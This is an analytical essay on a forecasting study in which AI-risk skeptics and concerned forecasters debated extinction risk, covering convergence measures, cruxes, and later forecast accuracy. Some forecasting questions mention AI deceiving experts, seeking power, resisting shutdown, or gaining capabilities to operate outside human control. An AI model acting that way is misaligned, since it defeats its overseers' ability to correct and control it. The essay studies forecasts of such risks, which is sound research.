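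The gap in percentage points can shrink even when neither group has persuaded the other. Suppose both groups had read the same reassuring news and each had cut its odds by a quarter. The concerned group would have gone from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics from 0.10% to 0.075%. The gap would have shrunk to 19.9 percentage points, as it did in the real study, but in powers of ten it would have stayed at 2.52. Since much of the concerned group's fall seems to have come from policy news, the 8% figure is probably the better guide to how far the two groups moved towards each other, though even that may overstate it.

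It also gives a better sense of how far apart they remained. Halving the starting gap, measured in powers of ten, would have required one group to move to about 1.8% while the other stood still. The concerned group would have had to drop from 25%, or the skeptics to raise their estimate eighteenfold. Only two skeptics and no concerned participants started within a factor of two of 1.8%.

The means converged less than the medians. The skeptics' mean fell during the project, mainly because the two most worried skeptics became less worried. The gap between the means shrank by about 16% in percentage points but only about 2% in powers of ten. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would be less reliable, because the result would depend heavily on the typing error. Correcting that one forecast raises the skeptics' average by 0.27 powers of ten, more than the entire narrowing between the medians.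 With 11 people in each group, none of these differences is strong evidence. The safest reading is that the gap between the medians stayed above two powers of ten and that the debate itself closed very little of it.

### If AI killed most people but not everyone

The gap might exist because the skeptics accept that AI could kill billions of people but doubt that it would kill everyone. The organisers therefore also asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32%, and the skeptics' was 1%.

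Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer than those for existential catastrophe. They are closer in powers of ten, with a gap of 1.67 instead of 2.32, but further apart in percentage points, with a gap of 31 instead of 19.9. The groups disagreed strongly by either measure, so the dispute can't be only about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

The medians give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement concerns the fate of the survivors. The concerned group's probability of existential catastrophe is about 63% of its probability of mass death (20% against 32%), while the skeptics' is 12% (0.12% against 1%). The skeptics thus seem much more confident that humanity would avoid existential catastrophe even after losing most of its people. But the groups differ more over whether the mass death would happen at all, which the concerned group considers 32 times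 as likely as the skeptics do. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in the probability of existential catastrophe, and the fate of the survivors accounts for about one-third. As with the tournament's medians, the calculation is crude, and humanity could also die out too slowly to meet the five-year condition.

The skeptics' 1% also includes disasters other than an AI acting against its makers. The organisers counted a disaster as caused by AI if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would believe that it could not have happened without AI developments after 2022. For existential catastrophe, the panel is hypothetical. Blake, a skeptic who put the risk of mass death at 1.5%, thought this wording was critical. If terrorists used AI to design a lethal virus, or if AI upset the balance of power and a nuclear war followed, the disaster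 would probably count. Blake expected AI to be so widespread by 2100 that almost any disaster on this scale, short of an asteroid strike, would involve it.

Blake didn't think the gap should matter much for policy, and wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'".

### Did the two sides understand each other?

The groups' failure to converge would not be very interesting if they had simply misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, the organisers asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with the arguments its opponents gave for that view.

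The skeptics offered six main arguments for a low risk:

1. Many separate things would have to go wrong in a short time.
2. Killing everyone is hard.
3. Theoretical arguments deserve limited weight without real examples.
4. There is little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people.
5. People will probably find ways to align and control AI, meaning to give it the goals they intend and to stop it if that fails.
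6. The year 2100 is too soon.

The concerned group's summary of the skeptics' case included the first, second, third and fifth points, and some members put them very well. One, called Stella, wrote that the case for AI risk relies on long chains of reasoning with vague concepts and no direct evidence, and that such arguments "are often wrong". The summary left out the fourth and sixth points, although a few individual answers touched on them. This omission is notable because Rosenberg and colleagues identify AI's likely goals and the speed of its development as two of the main sources of the disagreement.

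The concerned group also gave six arguments. Five appear in the skeptics' summary: past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented, progress is fast, alignment is a hard technical problem, competition may make developers careless, and AI systems with many different goals may all seek resources and resist being shut down (instrumental convergence). The skeptics also included the argument that people should take precautions against extreme dangers even when they are unlikely, which the concerned group stressed much less. Blake wrote one answer as if from the other side, beginning "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", which at least suggests some practice in imagining how the skeptics looked to their opponents.

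A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics left out the argument that survival itself requires many things to go right. The criticism is fair, since this argument mirrors the skeptics' own leading one. But the omission may not show much, because Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who made the point in the survey, in three words.

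The survey is a fairly easy test of understanding. After two months of debate, most people could probably list their opponents' main arguments even if they didn't see why anyone finds them convincing. The Adversarial Collaboration Project's standard is that each group approves the other's summary, but the organisers didn't ask for this approval and judged the match between the lists themselves. A harder test would have mixed genuine statements with opponents' imitations and checked whether participants could tell them apart.

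The organisers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether they felt understood. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied or very satisfied and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some people added that the other side was misunderstanding their arguments or had its facts wrong. These ratings show that most participants got on reasonably well, but someone can be satisfied with a polite opponent who has misunderstood their argument.

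Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding and lack of engagement "moderate" in the executive summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the evidence is better against some explanations than others. The hours, the calls and the survey make it unlikely that the skeptics gave low numbers because nobody had explained the case for AI risk to them. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that the concerned group had not fully taken in the skeptics' case, or that a deeper kind of understanding takes longer than eight weeks.

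## The search for events that would settle the dispute

Two months of argument barely changed the two groups' views, but a future event might still change them. The organisers asked participants to say in advance how the answer to each crux would change their estimate of the risk. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer to the best crux they found should remove about 5% of their disagreement.

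### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes during calls and in forum threads, and also considered ideas from a parallel project at the institute. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute's staff interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. Then, usually for three successive dates, they named events that had at least a 10% chance and would raise that probability a lot. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram of events that each make the final outcome more or less likely.

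The staff turned these trees into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their view of the risk. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. This is decent evidence that interviews are a better way to find cruxes than popularity, but only eight people rated the questions, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) reports that in August 2024 the institute invited the public to forecast the four most informative questions.

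In the collaboration, the organisers picked about 11 promising ideas every two weeks and turned them into short questions, 33 in all. Participants spent around ten minutes forecasting each of these, then about an hour on each of four in-depth questions. Three of the four were reworked short questions. The fourth, on whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, is the only one of the 37 that extends past 2030.

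For each crux, participants gave the probability of catastrophe, the probability that the crux would happen, and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers used those three numbers to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the crux did not happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which holds the study's data and code, gives the example of Eve, a skeptic who put the probability of catastrophe at 3%. She gave a crux about cyberattacks a 15% chance and said her forecast would stay at 3% if it happened. Her forecast must then also be 3% if the crux does not happen, so learning the outcome would not change it.

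The calculation fails if the three numbers are inconsistent. Someone who gives a crux a 20% chance, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it happens, can't put the overall risk at 0.1%, because the first two figures imply at least 0.2%. The organisers dropped 13 forecasts, about 2% of the total, for such contradictions.

### How much one person would learn

The value of information is the amount by which a person expects their uncertainty about the catastrophe to fall once they know the answer to the crux. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate it like this, with U for the catastrophe and C for the crux happening:

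value of information = P(C) × KL[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U if not C), P(U)]

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

KL[p, q] = p × log₁₀(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log₁₀((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

In their example, Alice gives the catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show certain dangerous autonomous capabilities by 2030. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The first change has a divergence of 0.00797 and the second 0.00267. Weighting them by 35% and 65% gives a value of information of about 0.0045.

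To interpret that number, we can compare it with the most Alice could learn. Uncertainty here is measured as entropy, which is zero for someone who is sure of the answer and highest for someone at 50%. At 20%, Alice's entropy is 0.217. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of it, so the crux, which removes 0.0045, provides about 2% of what she could learn.

The best crux resolving by 2030 had a median score of 2.4% of the maximum in the concerned group and 1.15% among the skeptics. If each participant's most informative crux is used instead, the medians are 5.3% and 9.5%. These last two figures are probably too high, because the highest score from about three dozen quick forecasts is likely to be partly due to chance.

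A crux can score low even if it could change a participant's forecast a lot. For example, a concerned participant with a forecast of 25% might see a 20% chance of an event that would cut it to 6%. If the event didn't happen, their forecast would rise only to about 30%. The crux would score about 5% for this participant because they expect the smaller change.

Skeptics can't consistently expect their forecasts to change nearly as much. As one of them worked out during a call, today's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts you expect to hold later. Suppose someone at 0.1% thinks there is a 15% chance that their forecast will later be above 1%. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be more than 0.15%, which is higher than their current 0.1%. To be consistent, they can give at most a 10% chance (0.1% ÷ 1%) to ending up above 1%.

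By the same rule, a skeptic at 0.12% can assign at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching the concerned group's 20%. The limit is much looser in the other direction. Someone at 20% could consistently expect an 80% chance of falling to 0.12%, if they expected to become almost certain of catastrophe otherwise. So if the groups expect to agree by 2030, they must mostly expect the concerned group to move toward the skeptics.

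### What each group would change its mind about

The table shows some of the main cruxes. Each figure is a group median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people and may not be as consistent with each other as one person's would be.

| Crux, by 2030 unless stated | Chance (concerned) | Chance (skeptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk if yes / if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
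| Evaluators find a set of dangerous autonomous capabilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
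| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economy grows 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| World economy grows over 15% in one year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 26% / 19.8% | 0.50% / 0.10% |

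For both groups, the most informative crux that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% in 2022, would put it at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates.

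Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated a change of mind among their peers as a sign that something convincing had happened by 2030, rather than planning to copy them. But participants read it this way only when they already trusted the judgment of the people involved. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their forecasts at all. One of them, Gus, said the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The concerned group would pay some attention to a shift among superforecasters, but that crux scored only 0.43% of the maximum for them.

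These cruxes don't help much in settling the dispute, because they don't specify what would change the peers' minds. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters themselves, so to some extent they were making their own level of concern depend on that of people like them.

The groups' other top cruxes did not overlap. The skeptics' cruxes involved concrete danger, such as an AI swinging an election on its own initiative, or a developer having to shut down an expensive system because it was seeking power. The concerned group cared more about progress on alignment. A theoretical solution that most experts accepted would cut their median to 2% and leave the skeptics' unchanged. McCaslin and colleagues found a similar difference in their small sample, where superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm and experts were more interested in alignment and advanced capabilities.

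Six cruxes had no value for the median member of either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, which people often discuss as an early sign of powerful AI. Some participants pointed out that growth had been that fast in the late 1990s, and others couldn't say whether it would be good or bad news about the risk. The groups' forecasts of whether growth would reach 15% didn't overlap (15% to 75% among the concerned, 0.1% to 11.2% among the skeptics), but participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

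### How much closer an answer would bring two people

Two people can both learn something from the answer to a crux and still disagree as much as before. The value of discrimination is the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce their disagreement. It is negative if the answer is expected to increase it.

To measure disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues add up what each person would gain in forecasting accuracy by adopting the other's probability, if the other were right. For two probabilities p and q, the sum simplifies to:

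disagreement = (p − q) × (log₁₀ of the odds of p − log₁₀ of the odds of q)

This is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in powers of ten, two measures that gave very different estimates of how far the groups had converged.

The strongest converging crux is whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models have a specified set of capabilities that would help them operate outside human control. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. This crux, in either its short or its in-depth version, was the best converging one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The next most common was best for seven pairs.

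In the study's example, Blake, a skeptic, gave the finding a 15% chance, and Yael, from the concerned group, gave it 31.5%. Multiplying their odds and taking the square root gives a compromise probability of 22.2%, which is the weight for a positive answer.

| | Blake's risk | Yael's risk | Gap in percentage points | Gap in powers of ten | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 2.17 | 0.493 |
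| Capabilities found (weight 22.2%) | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 2.30 | 0.696 |
| Not found (weight 77.8%) | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 2.09 | 0.401 |
| Weighted average afterwards | | | 21.7 | 2.13 | 0.466 |
| Expected narrowing | | | 4.6% | 1.7% | 5.35% |

The last column reproduces the published result of 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues also say that the gap should shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, but the second figure appears to be a mistake. They seem to have reduced 22.7 by 5.35%, although that percentage measures disagreement on the log scale, not in percentage points. Weighting the two gaps directly gives 21.7. In powers of ten, the unit for the width of a credal set, even this crux should narrow the gap by less than 2%.

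The gap between Blake and Yael would narrow only if evaluators found nothing. A positive finding would widen it, because Yael would raise her forecast by 7.6 percentage points and Blake by 0.02. The median skeptic would move much more than Blake, from 0.1% to 1%, but gives the finding only a 1% chance.

Yael herself shouldn't expect to move closer to Blake, at least in percentage points. If she uses her own 31.5% as the weight, the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points. With Blake's 15% it is 20.9. The expected narrowing therefore depends on giving some weight to Blake's view that the finding is unlikely. Since Blake's risk estimate hardly changes either way, the expected change in the gap is close to:

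(22.2% − 31.5%) × (30.5 − 19.4 points) = −1.0 point

This helps explain which cruxes bring the groups together. When skeptics think a piece of bad news is less likely than the concerned group does, the compromise probability is lower than the concerned group's own estimate. The news is then more likely to be absent than the concerned group expects, and its absence would reassure them. An example is the second-strongest converging crux by this measure, a hundredfold drop within one month in the computing power that a leading AI system needs. The concerned group gave it a 15% chance and the skeptics 2%.

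Good news that skeptics find less likely should widen the gap instead. The crux expected to widen it most is whether the alignment researchers will halve their estimates. In the study's example, Riley, who is concerned, would go from 30% to 15% if they did and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would not change her forecast either way. Both expect the researchers not to change their minds, so the most likely outcome is that Riley becomes more worried and the disagreement grows. The expected increase is 10.3%. This calculation uses a forecast of one in a billion for Claire, a figure that one skeptic later corrected to one in a million. Using the corrected figure would raise the expected increase only slightly, to 10.8%.

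The next most divisive crux for 2030 was whether the US would by then adopt at least four of 12 policy ideas from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The concerned group gave this a 65% chance and the skeptics 15%, and the question should widen their disagreement by about 7%. The question about 15% growth by 2070 should widen it by about 5%. A theoretical solution to alignment, a collapse in AI investment and an international pause in AI development should each widen it by 1% to 2%.

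If the concerned group is right about how likely the METR finding is, the skeptics will learn far more from it than they expect. When the organisers recalculated the skeptics' value of information using the concerned group's probabilities for the crux, the median rose about 120-fold, but it was still only about 3% of the concerned group's value of information for the same crux.

### Whether people would change their minds as they said

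All of these calculations rely on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened, and the collaboration gives some reasons to doubt that they do. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe rose to 37% if this happened. After about an hour's thought, the median fell to 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%.

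The concerned group had also said that policy cruxes would not change their forecasts much. But three of the six who lowered their forecasts during the project did so because of policy and public attention to the risk. People may react more to news as it arrives than to a short description of it beforehand.

Participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. The METR crux lets the evaluators set their own standard for what counts as an effective capability. James, a skeptic, thought a "yes" might mean that models only barely had the capabilities, and expected it to prompt stronger safeguards. In the concerned group, Xander thought a positive finding would bring the danger closer, while Zoe thought it would be slightly reassuring because it would show that testing worked. Some of these differences might disappear if everyone saw the actual evidence.

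The rankings are also uncertain because each group had only 11 people. The organisers drew repeated random samples from the participants to see how often the order changed. For the concerned group, the alignment researchers crux stayed near the top in nearly every sample. For the skeptics, the superforecaster crux ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of samples, and much of the order below it was due to chance.

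### How the cruxes will resolve

The exact wording matters for several of these questions. The mathematics crux was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving either the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. An AI would count as responsible if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judged that people had identified the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. The answer could therefore be "yes" even if a mathematician guided the work.

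The skeptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so a "yes" would surprise the concerned group more. But both groups expected the answer to hardly change their views of the risk. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 20% if it happened and 23.8% if it didn't, and the median skeptic expected to learn nothing. They may have underestimated their reaction, since they spent about ten minutes on the question, and the question didn't distinguish an early solution from one found just before the deadline.

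Another crux was whether there would be a significant example of power-seeking by an advanced model, defined as a demonstrated ability to deceive human experts over a sustained period. A model could deceive experts without trying to gain power, so people might disagree about whether a given case counts. The concerned group gave this crux a 15% chance and the skeptics 5%. If it happened, the skeptics' median would rise to 0.22%, while the concerned group's would be 18%, slightly lower than if it didn't happen.

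Early results are skewed toward "yes", because most of these questions can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Several others, including the skeptics' top crux about superforecasters, depend on a poll, survey or statistic from 2030 itself. The delay matters most for the METR crux, because the expected narrowing comes from a "no". If Yael had thought the finding equally likely at any time before the deadline, three and a half years without it would lower her forecast from 22.9% to only about 21.6%. That is less than halfway to the 19.4% she expected to reach if nothing was found by the end of 2030.

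## How the 2022 forecasts have fared

Most of the collaboration's cruxes will stay open until 2030, but some of the tournament's questions have already resolved. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

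The institute measured accuracy in standard deviations. The most accurate group in the tournament beat the least accurate by 0.18, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields scored almost the same.

Superforecasters and domain experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. Even so, there was only weak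 evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and they did not beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. That makes the 38 questions a poor test of the dispute about AI. People who worry about AI think something unprecedented will happen in the coming decades, and a forecaster who always predicts continuity will score well as long as it hasn't happened.

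Taking the median also helps only to a point. It cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most people share, and the two groups shared an error about AI.

### Faster AI, slower green technology

AI progressed faster than either group expected. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The benchmarks are MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

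| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts gave these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The experts were therefore less surprised, but they too had considered each one less likely than not.

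By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes for the superforecasters and 600,000 for the experts.

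In all these cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Specialists may tend to expect rapid change in their own field, in which case the AI experts did better because they happened to work in a field that did change rapidly. The climate and AI experts were mostly different people, and two climate questions can't establish a general tendency, but the answers to them are a reason not to credit the AI experts' better forecasts entirely to insight into AI.

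### Why 65 to 1 is too strong

One way to weigh the AI results is with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable one view made an observed outcome than another view did. The last column of the table gives it for each result. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

On that assumption, the experts' forecasts gave the four outcomes a joint probability of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters' gave them about 1 in 32,000. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI would now be more than 98% sure that the experts were right. Evidence that strong might justify dropping the superforecasters' view of AI altogether.

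But the four outcomes were not independent. General-purpose language models achieved the high scores on all three benchmarks, and language models reached the gold standard at the Olympiad. More computing power and better training improved these models at many tasks at once, so a forecaster who underestimated that general improvement would get all four questions wrong through a single mistake.

A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose that AI progress will be either fast or slow. If it is fast, each of four milestones has an 80% chance, and if it is slow, none of them will happen. Experts give fast progress a 30% chance and superforecasters 10%. The experts' probability for each milestone is then 24% and the superforecasters' is 8%, not far from the real averages. The ratio for each milestone is 3, and multiplying four of them gives 81. The correct calculation uses the probability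 that all four happen:

- Experts: 30% × 0.8⁴ = 12.3%
- Superforecasters: 10% × 0.8⁴ = 4.1%

The ratio is still 3. Once the first milestone has shown that progress is fast, the two groups agree on how likely the other three are, so those three provide no further evidence about which group was right.

Winning Olympiad gold takes long chains of reasoning that MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, does not require, so it probably tested something that MMLU did not. The real ratio should therefore be somewhat above 3, but much closer to 3 than to 65.

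The difference moderately affects the risk estimate. Someone who initially gives equal weight to the experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters' 0.38% would start with an average of 1.7%. Treating the four results as a single outcome, with a ratio of about 2.8, would give the experts 74% of the weight and raise the average to 2.3%. A ratio of 65 would raise it to almost 3%.

Even the smaller increase may be too large. The four results come from a set of 38 on which the groups tied overall, so the superforecasters must have done better on the other 34. The calculation also assumes that people who forecast benchmarks better also judge extinction risk better, and the tournament's data give little support for that.

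### Accurate forecasters were no more or less worried

The institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The forecasters who best predicted actual events did not give lower estimates of risk. This weakens one argument for the low numbers, Hadshar's point that they came from the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts.

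Short-run accuracy may still be related to judgment about long-run risk. Each person answered only some of the questions, so luck had a large influence on individual scores and could have hidden a real correlation. Most of the topics were also outside AI. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might well go with higher estimates of AI risk, since the AI experts did better on those questions and were more worried. But that correlation could simply reflect the difference between the groups, so one would also have to check whether the more accurate forecasters within each group were more worried.

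Epoch AI found something similar when it analysed an AI survey in which 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Respondents' median forecasts were close to the actual results on most of the benchmarks. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, they predicted a score of 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Those who expected such machines by 2030 generally made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

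Epoch AI also points out that people can expect slow progress towards human-level AI without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly. They may think benchmarks are a poor measure of what matters, in which case even a rapid rise in scores would not count against their view. Tournament participants also agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, and questions on which two groups nearly agree can't do much to show which group is right.

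### Did the low risk estimates depend on slow progress?

If the superforecasters thought extinction unlikely because they expected AI to improve slowly, they should now raise their estimates. If they had other reasons, fast progress may not change their estimates much.

The superforecasters expected slower progress than the AI experts did. According to Hadshar's account of the tournament's AI timeline forecasts, they gave AGI a 20.5% chance of arriving by 2050, while the experts gave it 46%. One of the two central questions in the teams' written discussions of AI risk was whether AI would become capable enough in time. Some participants argued that making models larger would stop working without new breakthroughs, and that past predictions of advanced AI had a poor record.

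The survey after the tournament makes it possible to estimate how much this mattered. The superforecasters whose median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption of AGI by 2070 gave that arrival a 13% chance. For these numbers to fit together, the risk without AGI by 2070 has to be about 0.11%:

0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11% ≈ 0.225%

Keeping those two conditional risks fixed, we can see what a superforecaster should say after becoming more confident that AGI is coming.

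| Chance of AGI by 2070 | Implied risk of extinction by 2100 |
| --- | --- |
| 13% | 0.225% |
| 50% | 0.55% |
| 90% | 0.91% |
| 100% | 1% |

By the superforecasters' own figures, certainty that AGI would arrive by 2070 would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 only about fourfold. These figures are medians from 78 people, and the calculation may not match what any one of them thought. It may also understate the change for someone who now expects AGI around 2030, because "by 2070" includes arrivals that leave only 30 years before 2100. When the survey extended the deadline to 2200, the superforecasters' median rose to 3%. An early arrival might therefore justify an estimate between 1% and 3%, close to what the AI experts said in 2022. But the experts would have to raise their estimate too, since they gave 6% for extinction by 2100 if AGI came by 2070.

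The teams' other arguments for a low risk do not depend on when advanced AI arrives. They argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting down millions of people in remote places. They also argued that people would defend themselves, and might refuse to give AI control of critical systems or might regulate it well enough to keep it safe. A superforecaster who relied on these arguments in 2022 can accept that MATH and MMLU scores rose quickly without changing the forecast.

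The collaboration provides the best evidence that some of them thought this way. Hadshar reports that the median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, close to the concerned group's 88%. Yet the skeptics put existential catastrophe at 0.12%, and progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux. Their low estimate did not depend on believing that powerful AI was impossible this century. But they may have expected it late in the century, and they may not be representative of the tournament's other superforecasters, because the organisers had recruited them for their low estimates.

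On balance, the benchmark results support a modest increase in the superforecasters' estimates, probably by less than a factor of ten. The right increase will vary by forecaster. Someone who dismissed the progress of 2022 as hype should raise their forecast or find a better reason to keep it.

### AI in late 2026 and the questions due in 2030

Progress has stayed fast since the institute did its scoring. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026. In April, AI was already 80% reliable on software tasks that take people three hours, a level most forecasters expected only at the end of the year. By July, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $100 billion. AI even forecasts well, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached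 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes. However, large effects on economic output and employment had not appeared.

Todd reports that AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher had not expected such a result until about 2054. The collaboration's mathematics crux is therefore likely to resolve "yes". The skeptics gave it a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so a "yes" would favour the skeptics by a likelihood ratio of 2. Because the result is one of the most striking AI achievements so far, this would count against the idea that people who think the risk is low must also underestimate AI.

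Several of the tournament's remaining questions will resolve in 2030. The most direct one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, so the answer depends on his judgment of what counts as AGI. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (99% ÷ 91%). However, the 9% is the median of only five people's forecasts. The median among the tournament's experts from all fields was 3%, which would reduce the first ratio to 3 to 1.

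Another question has more concrete criteria. It asks when a single AI system will be able to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. If such a system arrived before 2030, it would fall clearly outside the superforecasters' range and would also be earlier than the experts thought likely.

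The economic questions may matter more for the dispute. They cover labour force participation in rich countries, US spending on computer research and development, and the share of the US economy from software and information services. AI has already done better on tests than the superforecasters expected, but they could still be right that it will change the wider world slowly. If these economic figures also move sharply by 2030, that view will be harder to defend.

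The extinction forecasts will provide almost no evidence in 2030. The superforecasters put extinction from AI by then at 0.0001% and the experts at 0.02%, so humanity's survival would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 1.0002. The institute plans instead to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long-run risks. Those questions at least cover a longer period than the first 38, so the world will have had more time to change.

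## What experts and superforecasters forecast in 2025 and 2026

The tournament's next questions don't resolve until 2030, but there is already some evidence of how experts and superforecasters have reacted to fast AI progress. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed both groups about once a month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run for three years.

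### A panel without debates

The panel has 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the US public and more than 300 experts. The experts are a broader group than the tournament's, with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Twenty of the industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

Panelists give forecasts and write down their reasons, but the institute doesn't pair them with opponents or ask them to persuade anyone. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports a median of 44 minutes per survey. At that pace, twelve surveys covering all aspects of AI would take less than nine hours, whereas the median skeptic in the collaboration spent 80 hours on AI risk alone.

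The panel can therefore show how forecasts change as events unfold, but it can't test the effect of a long debate. Panelists aren't fully isolated from debate, though, because they can read the institute's published results and follow the public argument about AI.

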